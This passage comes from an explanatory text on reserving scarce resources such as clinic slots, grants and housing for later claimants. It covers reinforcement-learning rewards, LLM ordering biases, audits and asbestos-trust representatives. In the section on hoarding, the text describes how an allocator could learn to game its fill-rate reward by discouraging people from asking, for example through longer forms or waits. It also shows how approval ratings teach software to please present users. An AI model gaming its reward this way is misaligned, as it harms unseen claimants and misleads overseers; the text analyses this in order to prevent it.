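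A grant fund that announces a shortage can set off a rush to apply, as the September 11th fund did, unless it considers all the applications in a round together.

On a computing cluster, users can label their own jobs as high priority, and the operator often can't judge whether the work is urgent. The operator could give each team a monthly allowance of high-priority hours, so that using the label on one job leaves fewer hours for the next. Publishing the busy hours carries less risk, because users gain by moving flexible jobs to quieter times, as Shihipar advised Claude's users to do. Moving those jobs also frees capacity for people who cannot wait.

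## Training an allocator to provide for later claimants

In the examples so far, people wrote the clinic's rule and software applied it. An allocator can also learn a rule from feedback. In *reinforcement learning*, it makes decisions, receives a numerical score called a reward based on the results, and shifts towards the decisions that led to higher rewards. Whether it learns to keep anything for later claimants depends on whether the reward reflects what happens to them.

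### Why the approval of present users is a poor guide

Developers often train LLMs on people's ratings of individual replies. Suppose the clinic trains its booking software this way, asking each patient for a thumbs up or down as soon as the software has answered. A routine patient who calls at nine gives a thumbs up if she gets an appointment and a thumbs down if she is refused. The urgent patient who will call at three wanting the same slot hasn't called yet, so she gives no rating. When she calls and finds nothing left, her thumbs down counts against the reply she got at three, when the software had no slot to offer, rather than against the nine o'clock booking that used up the slot. The software therefore learns to book everyone who calls until no slots are left.

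Adding up the whole day's ratings would link the two decisions but would not be enough. If 25 routine patients and five urgent ones ask on an average day, a clinic with no reserve pleases 20 of the 30, or 67%. With six protected slots it pleases 18.5, or 62%, although its score rises from 20 to 32. A thumbs up from a patient with chest pain counts the same as one from a patient who wants a medication review, and Littlewood's rule reserves nothing when values are equal. The reward therefore has to reflect need as well as timing. Even then, people who never manage to ask will give no rating.

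### Raters who see the whole day

One remedy is to show trained raters a full day's record, including the urgent callers whom the software turned away. The raters can compare two versions of the software on the same calls and choose the better one. This lets them see the late claimants, but raters who judge one day at a time will still favour too small a reserve.

One version of the software might protect five slots for urgent patients and another six. On 62% of days, no more than five urgent patients call, and the five-slot version is ahead by one routine visit. On the other 38%, the six-slot version is ahead by 3 points. Six slots are better on average, but five slots win most single-day comparisons. The clinic can correct this by asking raters how much better one record is than the other, or by showing them ten days at a time, in which case six slots win about 80% of the comparisons. Raters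 also need to see the forecast the software had, or they will blame the software for bad luck.

### Rewards that wait for the last arrival

Instead of using raters, the clinic can calculate the reward at closing time, with 1 point for each routine visit and 4 for each urgent one. This rewards exactly what the clinic wants if those values are right. But the software gets only one score for 30 decisions, and much of that score is due to luck. With six protected slots, the daily score has a standard deviation of about 6 points even when the policy stays the same.

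Subtracting the hindsight benchmark from each day's score roughly halves this variation, to about 3 points. The software cannot influence the benchmark, so the best policy stays the same, but the software should need fewer days to find it. A grant fund with one round a year would still wait far too long for its rewards, so it has to train its allocator in a simulation or on past records.

### A minimum fill rate for late claimants

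The clinic can also set a floor under the fill rate of late claimants and maximise the score subject to that floor:

maximise E[ Σ *v*ᵢ*x*ᵢ ] over all claimants *i*,

subject to E[ Σ *x*ᵢ over *L* ] ≥ *φ* × E[ Σ *d*ᵢ over *L* ]

and Σ *x*ᵢ ≤ *S* on every day.

- *d*ᵢ is what claimant *i* needs, and *x*ᵢ is what the allocator gives, which lies between zero and *d*ᵢ.
- *v*ᵢ is the value of one unit to that claimant.
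- *L* is the group of late claimants, here the urgent callers.
- *φ* is the minimum fill rate.
- *S* is the supply, here 20 slots.
- E is an average over all the days that might occur, because the allocator has to settle on a policy before it knows who will come.

Suppose the clinic sets the floor *φ* at 95%. Six protected slots meet 90% of urgent need on average and seven meet 94.9%, so the clinic has to protect eight. During training, the software can enforce the floor by adding a bonus to the reward for each urgent visit. It raises the bonus when the fill rate is below the floor and lowers it when the rate is above. The bonus settles near 3.5, so an urgent visit counts as 7.5 instead of 4. Setting the floor is therefore another way to choose the value of an urgent visit, and perhaps an easier one for staff and patients to discuss. At the original values, the floor lowers the average score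 only from 32.0 to 31.5.

A sensible combination would use the closing-time score for most of the training and the floor to guard against badly chosen values. Raters could then review whole weeks for harms the score leaves out, such as an urgent patient having to call four times.

### Practising on simulated arrivals

A clinic can't let software learn by turning away thousands of real patients, so early training has to take place in a simulator. Hassanzadeh and colleagues, whose formula for reserving under uncertain need appeared earlier, also trained a policy by reinforcement learning.

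1. The simulator draws the first requests. It shows the allocator every request so far, all past awards and the remaining budget.
2. The allocator chooses an amount for each claimant who is asking now.
3. The simulator calculates the reward. It takes the logarithm of the total useful amount that each of these claimants has received, and rewards the increase.
4. It deducts the awards from the budget and draws the next requests.
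5. After the last step, the learning program adjusts the policy towards the choices that led to more total reward, and a new round begins with a new budget.

Because the reward uses a logarithm, raising a claimant from 10 units to 20 gives a reward of 0.69, while raising another from 40 to 50 gives 0.22. The allocator therefore gains by saving units for someone who will arrive with nothing. The rewards also add up to the fairness of the final allocation, so the allocator gets feedback at every step while still learning to make the final allocation fair.

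The researchers trained the policy with ten claimants, ten time steps and budgets of 40% to 80% of expected need. The policy received no information about future demand, whereas their formula used the true averages and standard deviations. When each claimant made about two requests, the policy scored 35.11 on their fairness measure, the formula 35.01 and the hindsight benchmark 35.74. With about four requests each, the formula scored 47.12 and the policy 47.00. These differences are tiny compared with the variation between simulated rounds. Training replaced an explicit forecast but brought little improvement over the formula. With about two requests each, the policy also left 4.4% of the usable budget unspent, compared with 0.5% for the formula.

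*Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Amalina and An, 2026) deals with patients who book an appointment and then miss it, which is a different kind of absence. The training problem is similar because the result of a booking appears only days later. The simulator covers 14 days with about 100 requests a day. For each request, it predicts the chance that the patient will miss the appointment, and the software books the patient alone, books two patients into one slot or refuses the request.

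The software receives its highest reward if exactly one patient attends the appointment. Because that feedback comes late, it also receives a provisional reward at booking, based on the probability of that outcome. If two patients each have a 40% chance of attending, the chance that exactly one attends is 40% if the software books one of them and 48% if it books both, so it should book both. If each has a 70% chance of attending, the figures are 70% and 42%, so it should book only one.

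Amalina and An trained ten policies that gave different weights to filling slots, avoiding double attendance and keeping expected attendance close to one patient per slot. Under nine of them, 76% to 79% of slots had exactly one patient, compared with 64% under single booking and 68% to 71% under fixed rules for double booking. Under the tenth, which was rewarded only for avoiding double attendance, the figure was 63.5%. That policy was also no better at avoiding double attendance than one that put most of its weight on expected attendance. In these tests the software found a place for every request, so it never had to refuse one patient to protect a later one.

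### Practising with forecasts that are wrong

If a simulator always follows the forecast, training doesn't teach the allocator to allow for forecast errors. In Amalina and An's simulator, patients attend with exactly the probabilities given to the software. When the researchers changed those probabilities by 3% in testing, the reward generally moved by less than 1%. Changes of 5% did more harm, especially when the forecast overestimated how many patients would stay away.

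Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested their formulas with forecasts that were up to 50% too high or too low. When forecasts were too high, money was left unspent, and when they were too low, it ran out before the later claimants arrived. The version that subtracts part of the uncertain need performed best under these errors, partly because the researchers could tune the subtraction to the size of the errors. Neither study trained a policy on wrong forecasts to see whether that would improve its performance.

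In the clinic example, software trained only on steady days, with an average of five urgent calls, learns to protect six slots. If half the real days average two calls and half average eight, it will turn away an average of 1.2 urgent patients a day. Software trained on the mixed days will protect eight slots and turn away 0.6. It can also learn to hold more slots after a busy morning, which it could not learn from steady days alone.

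A good simulator would therefore draw a new true average for each day, sometimes far from the forecast it shows the allocator. It would include days when everybody calls late and days when nobody calls. The mix still has to be realistic, because an allocator that sees a disaster on every second training day will learn to reserve for disasters.

### Learning from housing records in Los Angeles

An allocator can learn from an institution's past decisions when there are years of them. Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues did this for housing in Los Angeles County in *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023). According to the updated paper, in June 2024 the county had more than 75,000 unsheltered people and about 28,600 permanent housing places, many already occupied.

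Many American communities have relied on a survey that scores people's vulnerability from 0 to 17. It recommends permanent supportive housing for scores of 8 or more, short-term rent subsidies for scores of 4 to 7, and services without housing for lower scores. Tang and colleagues object that these cut-offs don't account for who benefits most from each kind of help, or for how many people will seek help and how many homes will become available.

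Their policy estimates each person's chance of leaving homelessness with each kind of help, then subtracts a bid price that reflects what the same help could achieve for others. Each person joins the queue for the help with the highest resulting score. Suppose the bid price is 0.25 for supportive housing, 0.05 for a rent subsidy and zero for services. Someone with chances of 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50 has scores of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.50, so she joins the queue for a subsidy, although supportive housing would help her most. Someone with chances of 0.70, 0.40 and 0.30 joins the queue for supportive housing. Within each queue, people receive help in order of arrival. The bid price keeps scarce homes for those who gain most from them, including people who have not yet arrived.

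The records show how each person fared with the help they received, but not how they would have fared with something else. Tang and colleagues therefore assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the case managers' choices and the results, and that every kind of person had some chance of receiving every kind of help. The second assumption is doubtful wherever case managers followed the cut-offs strictly. Nobody with a score of 3 would then have received supportive housing, so collecting more such records would not show how these people would do in it.

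On the county's data, the policy raised exits from homelessness by an estimated 5.16%, or about 500 people a year, and versions that treated racial groups more equally did almost as well. These estimates come from records rather than a trial, so they may be too optimistic in the same way as the simulated gains in refugee placement. The prices also depend on the number of recorded arrivals, which leaves out people who never reach a shelter or an outreach worker. This makes the prices too low and the policy too generous to those who are present.

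A clinic's records are easier to learn from in one respect. If the clinic logs every call, including those it refuses, it can replay last year's days under any protection level, because the number of people who fall ill doesn't depend on how many slots it reserves. But it can't learn from this what would have happened to the health of a patient it turned away.

### How LLMs choose a quantity

An LLM can make allocation decisions without any of this training, so its existing habits matter. Researchers have studied them mostly through the *newsvendor problem*, in which a seller chooses how much to stock before knowing demand, and unsold stock is worthless. This problem has the same structure as Littlewood's rule. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) sets the selling price at 12 and makes every demand from 1 to 300 equally likely. If a unit costs 3, each missed sale forgoes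 a profit of 9 and each unsold unit loses 3, so the seller should order enough to cover demand 75% of the time, which is 225 units. If a unit costs 9, the best order is 75.

Each model played 15 rounds and learned the actual demand and its profit after each one. The table shows the average orders, along with those of people in an experiment from 2000.

| | Best order 225 | Best order 75 |
|---|---|---|
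| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |
| People | 177 | 134 |

Average demand was about 150. When the best order was 225, GPT-4 ordered less than halfway from the average to 225. When the best order was 75, GPT-4 ordered more than the average, which is a larger error than a pull to the middle would produce. The models often justified their orders as a "balance" between risks, and some calculated the right quantity and then ordered a different one.

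Giving the models the formula helped. In a further test with the formula in the prompt and demand between 901 and 1,200, GPT-4o came within about 0.1% of the best order. LLaMA-8B was still up to 11% away, partly because it made arithmetic mistakes.

An allocator with the same habit would reserve too little for late claimants when they have the most at stake and too much when they have the least. If an urgent visit is worth ten routine ones, the clinic should protect eight slots. An allocator that moved from the average of five towards eight by the same proportion as GPT-4 did would protect six, and would turn away an urgent patient about every two days instead of every eight. If an urgent visit is worth only 1.25 routine ones, the clinic should protect three slots. An allocator that stayed at five would leave about nine slots empty every ten days instead of two. This is an extrapolation,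 since Liu and colleagues asked the models to order stock, not set a reserve.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, found large differences in how far models' orders were pulled from the best order, scored as 0, toward average demand, scored as 1. GPT-4o scored close to 1 and GPT-4.1 about 0.4, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no pull. Telling Qwen-2.5 to reflect before answering cut its score from 0.70 to about 0.26. Gemini did less well in a simulated supply chain, where its orders swung more widely than any other model's. Liu and colleagues found that models chased the latest demand more than people do, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that they chased it less.

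All these models are old, and the figures may not hold for the leading models of late 2026. Still, 2026 studies of related tasks continue to find errors. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that LLMs give too little weight to stock ordered but not yet received, and that putting a more capable model in the supply chain did not fix this. The equivalent mistake on a computing cluster would be to overlook lent GPUs due back within the hour and so hold too many others idle. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026) describes a bias towards the mean that leads LLMs to underestimate the risk of running out when demand is usually low but occasionally very high, as it often is for late urgent claims.

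### How LLMs divide goods among people

Other experiments ask LLMs to divide goods or judge how others have divided them. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave four models ten problems in which a few people placed different values on three to six goods. People who had solved the same problems in an earlier study often chose the division with the least inequality. The models rarely did, unless it also had other advantages. But when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could pick the fairest division from a list, they consistently picked the most equal one. An LLM might likewise handle a reserve better if it chose between written policies than if it had to devise one. In these problems, however, everyone who could receive a good was present from the start, and the model knew how much each person valued it.

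In the *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, an LLM assigns paid tasks, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models of differing ability. The score multiplies equality by the return on the work. The best of 20 LLMs scored 30.1, while a simple rule that gave each task to the recipient with the fewest so far scored 36.5. Random assignment scored 27.6, which beat 15 of the LLMs. The LLMs saw only the three latest rounds, which may have put them at a disadvantage against a rule that used a full tally. Threats and temptations in the prompt also pushed the LLMs towards fairer but less productive allocations. If pressure can move an allocator, only claimants who are present can apply it. The benchmark didn't test how LLMs treat absent claimants, because the same 12 recipients were present throughout.

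*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared LLMs with 150 people on identical questions. Each respondent played one of four pirates dividing ten items, and had to say whether their own share was acceptable or whether they wanted to swap. The models agreed with the matching person in 55% to 67% of cases. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model, agreed in 61% of cases, less often than the much smaller Phi-4. The models generally had a higher threshold than people for accepting a share. They tended to compare a share with a fair portion or with other people's shares when asked whether it was acceptable, but mostly considered their own gain when offered a swap.

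The researchers then trained two models on the human answers. Phi-4 improved on some questions, mainly by copying the most common answer, and Gemma-3's accuracy fell by more than 40% on questions about swaps. Han and colleagues blame the small amount of data and do not reject this kind of training in general. Copying the most common answer would be a particular problem for an allocator where people disagree, as they do about how much a present patient's claim should outweigh a later one's.

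All four pirates were present in every question. None of these three studies tests absent claimants, so they give no direct evidence of what an LLM would keep for someone who has not yet asked. Training on their data would not teach an LLM to provide for that person either.

### Hoarding, spending early and discouraging requests

An allocator *hoards* if its reward penalises refusing a latecomer but not leaving a unit idle. A clinic that rewarded only urgent visits would close all 20 slots to routine patients. Counting the value of the routine visits that a reserve displaces prevents this. Milder hoarding can arise by accident. In tests by Hassanzadeh and colleagues, the formula that reserved for average future need left 7% of the usable budget unspent when requests were rare, and it favoured claimants who tended to ask late.

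A single setting, the *discount factor*, can cause the opposite failure. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies future rewards by this number, which is slightly below 1, for each step of delay. If the typical urgent patient calls 25 requests after the clinic has to decide on a slot, a factor of 0.95 shrinks the value of her visit from 4 to 1.1, and the clinic then protects two slots instead of six under Littlewood's rule. With a factor of 0.99, her visit is still worth 3.1 and the clinic keeps all six. Over longer delays, 0.99 is also too low. Amalina and An used that factor with about 100 requests a day, so if it applies at each request, a reward one day later counts for 37% of its value and a reward one week later for about a thousandth. Their provisional reward at booking helps offset this. Within the day, a clinic's factor should be 1, because it has no reason to value a three o'clock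 visit less than a nine o'clock one.

An allocator can also raise its fill rate by reducing the number of people who ask. If eight urgent patients call and there are four slots, the fill rate is 50%. If a longer questionnaire makes four of them give up, the rate rises to 100%, although the clinic has helped no more people. The allocator will then forecast less demand and reserve fewer slots. Software trained in a simulator with fixed arrivals can't learn to do this, because its actions there don't affect who asks. But if it continues to learn from real patients and controls the questions, the waiting time on the phone or the wording of refusals, it could learn to do this without anyone intending it.

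The reward used by Hassanzadeh and colleagues could be gamed in the same way outside a simulator. It carries a large penalty when a claimant asks and gets nothing but none when a claimant never asks, so an allocator could benefit from discouraging requests. To remove this incentive, a clinic can divide by an outside estimate of need, such as expected infections on its patient list, instead of the number of callers. It can also keep the intake process out of the allocator's control so that the allocator has no means of reducing requests.

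### Letting an LLM decide or having it call a rule

On this evidence, the safest use of an LLM is to have it call a fixed reserve rule instead of choosing the quantity itself. GPT-4o did far better with the formula than without it, and a one-line rule outscored every model on the welfare leaderboard. A fixed rule also gives the same answer whenever the inputs are the same. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) cites work by Long and colleagues in which LLMs' orders varied widely across repeated runs of the same supply-chain game. Those researchers added limits, such as budget caps, to prevent panic over-ordering.

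A rule alone cannot detect when its inputs are wrong. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes a formula that recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 units as on their way. The LLM paired with it identified many of those units as lost, corrected the figure to 390 and ordered 210 more. In another case, demand had been running at around 100 and then came in at 122, 121 and 145. The LLM treated this as a permanent rise and forecast about 145 to 150, which the paper presents as an overreaction to noise. *OptiRepair* (2026) reports that, in a benchmark of more than 1,000 inventory scenarios, LLMs combined with formulas did better than either alone.

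The clinic could divide the work in a similar way. The LLM would read patients' messages, the flu bulletin and the staff's notes, and propose changes to the forecast, with a reason for each. Ordinary code would check each proposal against limits, calculate the protection level and apply it. Without limits, an LLM that treated every day with nine or more urgent calls as an outbreak would keep enlarging the reserve, even though such days occur about twice a month when nothing has changed. The code could let the LLM add up to two expected calls because of a bulletin, but none because of one busy day. It could refer larger increases to a member of staff and require approval for any reduction.

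## Auditing how later claimants were treated

An allocator can follow a sound rule and still give late claimants too little. Its forecast may be out of date, staff may be giving reserved slots to persuasive routine patients, or an LLM may be misclassifying urgent messages. To find such failures, an auditor compares what happened to late claimants with what would have happened under a different rule or a different order of arrival.

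### Five days at the clinic

Suppose the 20-slot clinic protected six slots a day for five days and never released any. Every day, 25 routine patients asked for the other 14. A routine visit is worth 1 and an urgent visit 4.

| Day | Urgent calls | Urgent patients refused | Slots unused | Score | Score with hindsight | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 26 | 29 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 38 | 44 | 6 |
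| 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 34 | 35 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 30 | 32 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | 2 | 6 | 166 | 178 | 12 |

With no reserve, routine patients would have taken all 20 slots every day, for a total of 100.

Half the regret comes from day 2, when protecting eight slots would have raised the score from 38 to 44. But over all five days, no fixed level would have beaten six. Protecting eight would have lowered the total to 164, because more of the protected slots would have stayed empty on the other days. An auditor who looked only at day 2 could miss this and tell the clinic to protect eight.

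Days like the second are also common. If calls arrive independently and average five a day, about half of all five-day periods include a day with eight or more calls. A reserve of six then has an average regret of about 15 over five days, so a regret of 12 is slightly better than expected.

Five days are also too few to show that the rule is sound. If the true average had risen to six calls a day, the clinic should protect eight slots, but it would still get 26 or fewer calls in about a quarter of five-day periods.

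### Why complaints are a poor guide

The clinic refused 57 people over the five days, 55 of them routine patients. Without the reserve, it would have refused 25 routine patients and all 26 urgent ones, 51 in total. If every refused patient were equally likely to complain, the reserve would have led to more complaints, even though it raised the score from 100 to 166.

The real imbalance is probably larger, because a routine patient can see the empty slot she was denied, while an urgent patient who calls a clinic with no reserve learns only that it is full. The urgent patient cannot tell which earlier booking to complain about. User ratings also fail to capture this harm, as in the earlier example of booking software trained on them.

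### What the allocator must record

| Record | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Every request and its time, including abandoned calls and forms | To count people who were late or gave up |
| Every award and refusal, with the claimant's class and the reasons for it | To compare people with similar needs |
| The forecast at the time of each decision | To distinguish a bad forecast from bad luck |
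| The protection level, and who changed it | To check whether staff followed the rule |
| Every release and its time | To find releases that came too early or too late |
| Every idle unit and the reason | To distinguish an unused reserve from a missed appointment |
| The version of the rule, prompt and model | To run the same allocator again |

If the allocator makes some choices at random, it should also log the probability of each. *COPF* (2026), a framework for monitoring fairness in changing networks, requires this so that auditors can estimate what would have happened under other choices. For example, if the clinic protects extra slots on one day in ten, chosen at random, to measure demand, each such day can represent ten similar days.

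Logs have to last long enough for problems to appear. The National Law Review reported that several American asbestos trusts began destroying old records in April 2025, including those of some claimants they had paid at least ten years earlier. A clinic can protect privacy by deleting names early and keeping the times, classes and results.

### Replaying past days

A replay tests how the allocator, or a proposed replacement, would have handled real requests without knowing what came next.

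1. The auditor restores the allocator, its forecast and the free slots as they stood that morning.
2. She gives it the first request and hides all later ones.
3. She records its decision, updates the free slots and reveals the next request.
4. At closing time she calculates the score, the unused slots and the refusals.
5. She runs other rules on the same requests and compares them with one another and with the hindsight benchmark.

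Hiding later requests is hard because later information can also enter through updated records. The clinic's database might have replaced the label "routine" with a doctor's later finding that the problem was urgent, which would give the replayed allocator information that nobody had at nine o'clock. In *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of leak in systems that search collections of data and learn from earlier searches. They replayed the same searches with and without access to later ones. The leak raised the share of relevant items found by 2.6 to 5.2 percentage points. The memory they tested made searches worse than having no memory, and the leak hid between a third and a half of that harm.

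The proposed remedy is to check that every record the system used dates from before the decision, and to reject the run if even one does not. A suspiciously good score can also be a sign that the system used later information. In the five-day example, an allocator that knew each day's total in advance would score 178 instead of 166.

Even a clean replay has limits. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that past records reflect past selection, and that a new policy can change who asks in future. For instance, a replay cannot show that more refusals would discourage callers. The book recommends testing the replay software on invented cases with known answers, then checking the chosen policy on records from a later period that nobody used to develop it. *CASI* (2026) compared replayed and recorded value for 3,540 requests to a commercial retrieval system and found a correlation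 of only 0.346. The correlation may be low partly because the replayed system made its own choices instead of repeating the original ones.

### Shuffling the order of arrival

To see how much a person's result depended on when they asked, the auditor can rerun the allocator on a day's requests perhaps 1,000 times, shuffling the order each time. She then compares each person's actual result with how often they got a slot in the shuffled runs. If the allocator uses an LLM, she should first rerun the original order several times to measure how much its answers vary.

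On day 3, 25 routine patients asked first and five urgent patients called later. For the table, we assume that urgent patients use the reserved slots first.

| Share who get a slot | Actual order | Shuffled orders |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve: urgent | 0% | 67% |
| No reserve: routine | 80% | 67% |
| Six reserved: urgent | 100% | 100% |
| Six reserved: routine | 56% | 56% |

Urgent patients lose their slots because they call late, unless there is a reserve, in which case their timing makes no difference that day. But the average for routine patients doesn't show how sharply outcomes differ between individuals. The fifteenth routine patient to ask gets nothing in the actual order but would get a slot in 56% of the shuffled orders.

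An allocator can pass this test and still allocate badly. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*, tested five rules for settling conflicts between simulated agents, trying all 720 orders of six agents in eight situations. A rule that refused everyone who competed for the same space gave the same result in every order, but in a longer test at a doorway it got only 31% of the agents to their goals, compared with about 90% for both random priorities and serving requests in order. A rule that always favoured the agent with the lower identity number also passed the order test.

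The researchers also examined 30 recorded runs with LLM agents. In the steps they could reconstruct, no two agents competed for a space, so changing the rule made no difference. An auditor should therefore choose days when the clinic ran out of slots. Shuffling can also destroy real information, since a busy morning may be the first sign of an outbreak.

Collecting requests before deciding can remove the effect of arrival order. *Proposing, never assigning* (2026) describes a rule for allocating shifts at physics experiments. The rule repeatedly serves the institution that has received the smallest share of its quota, regardless of when requests arrived, and breaks remaining ties with a published random seed. Anyone with the same requests and seed can reproduce the allocation.

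### Inserting late test claims

The auditor can also add an invented urgent request to the end of each day and see whether it gets a slot. In the five-day example, it would get one on days 1, 3 and 4. That is 60% of the time, close to the 62% chance the forecast implies that a slot is left for one more caller, so the rule is working about as intended. If the same request came at nine o'clock, it would get a slot on all five days, but on days 2 and 5 one more real urgent patient would go without.

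This test can reveal problems with intake that a replay of recorded decisions would miss. A tester can report the same symptoms in simple English or over a poor phone line, and check whether the allocator assigns the same class. She should normally use a copy of the system, because a test booking in the live one could take a slot from a real patient. The invented messages should resemble real ones, since an LLM might treat an obviously artificial message differently. The test cannot measure how many real people face the same barrier, however many messages she sends.

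### Checking forecasts and fill rates

The auditor should check the forecast against requests, because completed visits would omit the two people refused on day 2. Calls averaged 5.2 a day over the five days, close to the forecast of five. She should also compare the predicted and actual use of individual slots. The forecast gave the sixth protected slot a 38% chance of being needed, and urgent patients needed it on two of the five days.

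If calls arrive independently, their daily average over 20 days would typically be within about half a call of the true figure, so a persistent error of one call a day would start to show. The average can look right even when the spread is wrong, as with the earlier mix of quiet and busy days, so she should also count the unusually busy days. This check can reveal a bad forecast, but it cannot show whether the clinic chose the right value for an urgent visit.

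Comparing fill rates for earlier and later callers shows who bore the shortage. The clinic met 24 of 26 urgent requests, or 92%. If 15 of the 26 patients called before noon, the fill rate was 100% for them and 82% for the 11 who called later, because both refused patients were among the last to call on day 2. Averbakh and colleagues propose a fairness standard that applies to each possible arrival, given that it occurs, as well as to the whole period. Meeting the standard at every arrival guarantees fairness over the whole period, but a good overall figure can hide poor treatment at particular times.

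The auditor should also compare groups in the same way, within each level of need, but be careful with small numbers. If ten of the 26 urgent callers lived in an outlying valley, both refused patients would come from there about one time in seven by chance alone. A gap that persisted for several months would deserve an explanation, but it would not by itself identify the cause, which could be the allocator, the bus timetable or the phone system.

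### Finding people who never applied

Apart from those using invented cases, these tests all start from actual requests, so they miss people who never made one. The clinic can survey a random sample of its patient list, asking who needed urgent care in the past month, whether they tried to get it and what stopped them. If 20 people in the sample needed care and eight of them never called, the clinic's records missed 40% of those who needed it. With so few people, the true share across the whole list could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 61%.

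An online survey would miss the patients whom the online booking form already excludes, so the clinic also needs to reach people through phone calls, interpreters and home visits. Outreach workers can look for unmet need at pharmacies, shelters and community centres. The people they meet aren't a random sample, so outreach is better for discovering a barrier than for estimating how many people it affects.

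No audit published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how arrival order affects a deployed allocator's decisions or how the allocator treats future demand. The order-shuffling study used simulated agents, and the leakage study used search systems. The Swiss refugee trial and Alibaba's production figures came from real allocations, but they measured employment, evictions and waiting times.

### A representative for people who are not yet ill

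Audit results matter only if someone can act on them, and absent claimants cannot. American bankruptcy law gives some of them a representative. A company with heavy asbestos liabilities can move present and future claims to a trust under section 524(g) of the Bankruptcy Code, which Congress added in 1994. The court must first appoint a legal representative to protect "persons that might subsequently assert" such claims (statute quoted in *Asbestos and Mass Tort Claims*, Law Journal Newsletters, 2004). Lawyers call this person the future claimants' representative.

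McGovern (2006) explains in *The Evolution of Asbestos Bankruptcy Trust Distribution Plans* that a trust's payment plan needs approval from the court, the future claimants' representative and 75% of the present claimants who vote. Present claimants benefit from large immediate payments, while the representative tries to conserve money. Once the trust is running, its trustees usually meet advisers for both groups two to four times a year.

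The trust for people harmed by products of Celotex, a building-materials company, illustrates the division of power. Under the original version of Celotex's *Settlement Trust Agreement*, since amended, the trustees must consult the representative on how they run the trust and process claims. They need the representative's consent to

- change the disease categories, their values or the medical criteria;
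- amend the trust agreement or the claims rules;
- merge claims handling with another organisation;
- end or change the quick, discounted payments that some claimants choose;
- appoint new trustees or reduce their number;
- close the trust.

A committee representing present claimants has the same rights of consultation and consent. If the representative refuses consent, the trustees and the representative can try mediation or a similar process. The trustees can then ask the bankruptcy court for permission, but they cannot act without consent or a court order. The representative can also put an issue on the trustees' agenda, hire experts at the trust's expense, and have complete access to the trust's staff, forecasters and information.

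### How the Celotex trust changes its payment rate

The list of matters requiring consent omits the *payment percentage*, the share of each claim's value that the trust pays. This is in effect the trust's fill rate, and the representative has only a right to be consulted on it.

Celotex Trust's *Fifth Amended and Restated Asbestos Personal Injury Claims Resolution Procedures* (2013) require the trustees to reconsider the percentage at least every two years. They estimate the number, types and values of present and future claims, then compare the total with the trust's assets and expected expenses. They must use the most likely estimates and may not give present or future claimants more protection against error than the other group. This prevents the trustees from favouring present claimants, but also from deliberately setting a low percentage to protect future ones.

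The rules allowed more caution at the start, when the forecasts were least certain. For the first two years, claimants who chose an individual review received half the initial percentage, then a second payment after the trustees had reviewed the rate. The trustees can still temporarily suspend payments if the current rate would harm people the trust has not yet paid.

The Celotex Asbestos Settlement Trust cut the percentage from 9.4% to 6.5% in July 2013 (Celotex Trust, *Payment Percentage Adjustment*, 2013) and raised it to 7.7% in October 2015 (Celotex Trust, *Payment Percentage Adjustment*, 2015). The payment on a claim valued at $100,000 was therefore $9,400 before the cut, $6,500 after it, and $7,700 after the increase. The trust consulted the representative again before cutting the percentage from 8% to 7% in 2023. Claimants generally receive the rate in force when the trust pays them,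 so the date of payment still affects how much they get.

### Doubts about the representatives

The US Trustee Program, which oversees bankruptcies for the Justice Department, has objected to several proposed representatives. According to White and Williams' *Garlock Five Years Later*, the program described them as part of a "closed group" whose advocacy might suffer because they wanted to be hired again. It also argued that two of them had failed in earlier cases to guard adequately against fraud, mismanagement and inflated fees. Such failures would especially hurt future claimants, because money spent on invalid claims or inflated fees is no longer available to them.

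The way companies choose representatives adds to the concern. In *Vara v. Duro Dyne Nat'l Corp*, the company negotiated a plan with present claimants and the proposed representative before it filed for bankruptcy. Four days after filing, it asked the court to appoint him. *Sorting Bugs and Features of Mass Tort Bankruptcy* describes a broader criticism that section 524(g) did too little for people who would discover their injuries later and gave too much leverage to lawyers with many clients.

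Representatives reply that the work requires rare expertise. Green (2003), in *Testimony of Prof. Eric D. Green*, told the US Senate that 13 people represented future claimants in 18 pending bankruptcies. Green, who was a representative in three of those cases, said that none of the 13 was a lawyer for asbestos victims or worked for a defendant or insurer, and that none had a share in the winnings. The American Bankruptcy Institute reported that a judge in Atlanta accepted a similar argument in the Fairbanks case and treated earlier service as a reason to appoint a candidate. Jones Day's *Third Circuit Sets Standard for Appointment of Future Claims Representatives* (2022) quotes the judge's requirement that future claimants have an "objective, independent, and effective advocate."

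In the Imerys Talc case, a federal appeals court required a future claimants' representative not only to have no conflicting interest, the usual test, but also to be independent of the company and have undivided loyalty to future claimants, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. Yet the court upheld the appointment of a representative whose law firm also worked for two of the insurers in a separate dispute, according to Justia's *In re: Imerys Talc America* (2022). Courts can therefore examine a candidate's loyalty and still leave him with an incentive to please the people who may recommend him next time.

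The representatives' record is harder to judge. Green said that forecasts of asbestos claims had always been seriously too low. The Manville trust halved its payments in 2001, although its future claimants had a permanent representative by then. This shows that a representative cannot protect a trust from a bad forecast, but future claimants might have done worse without one.

### Who could object for a clinic's later callers

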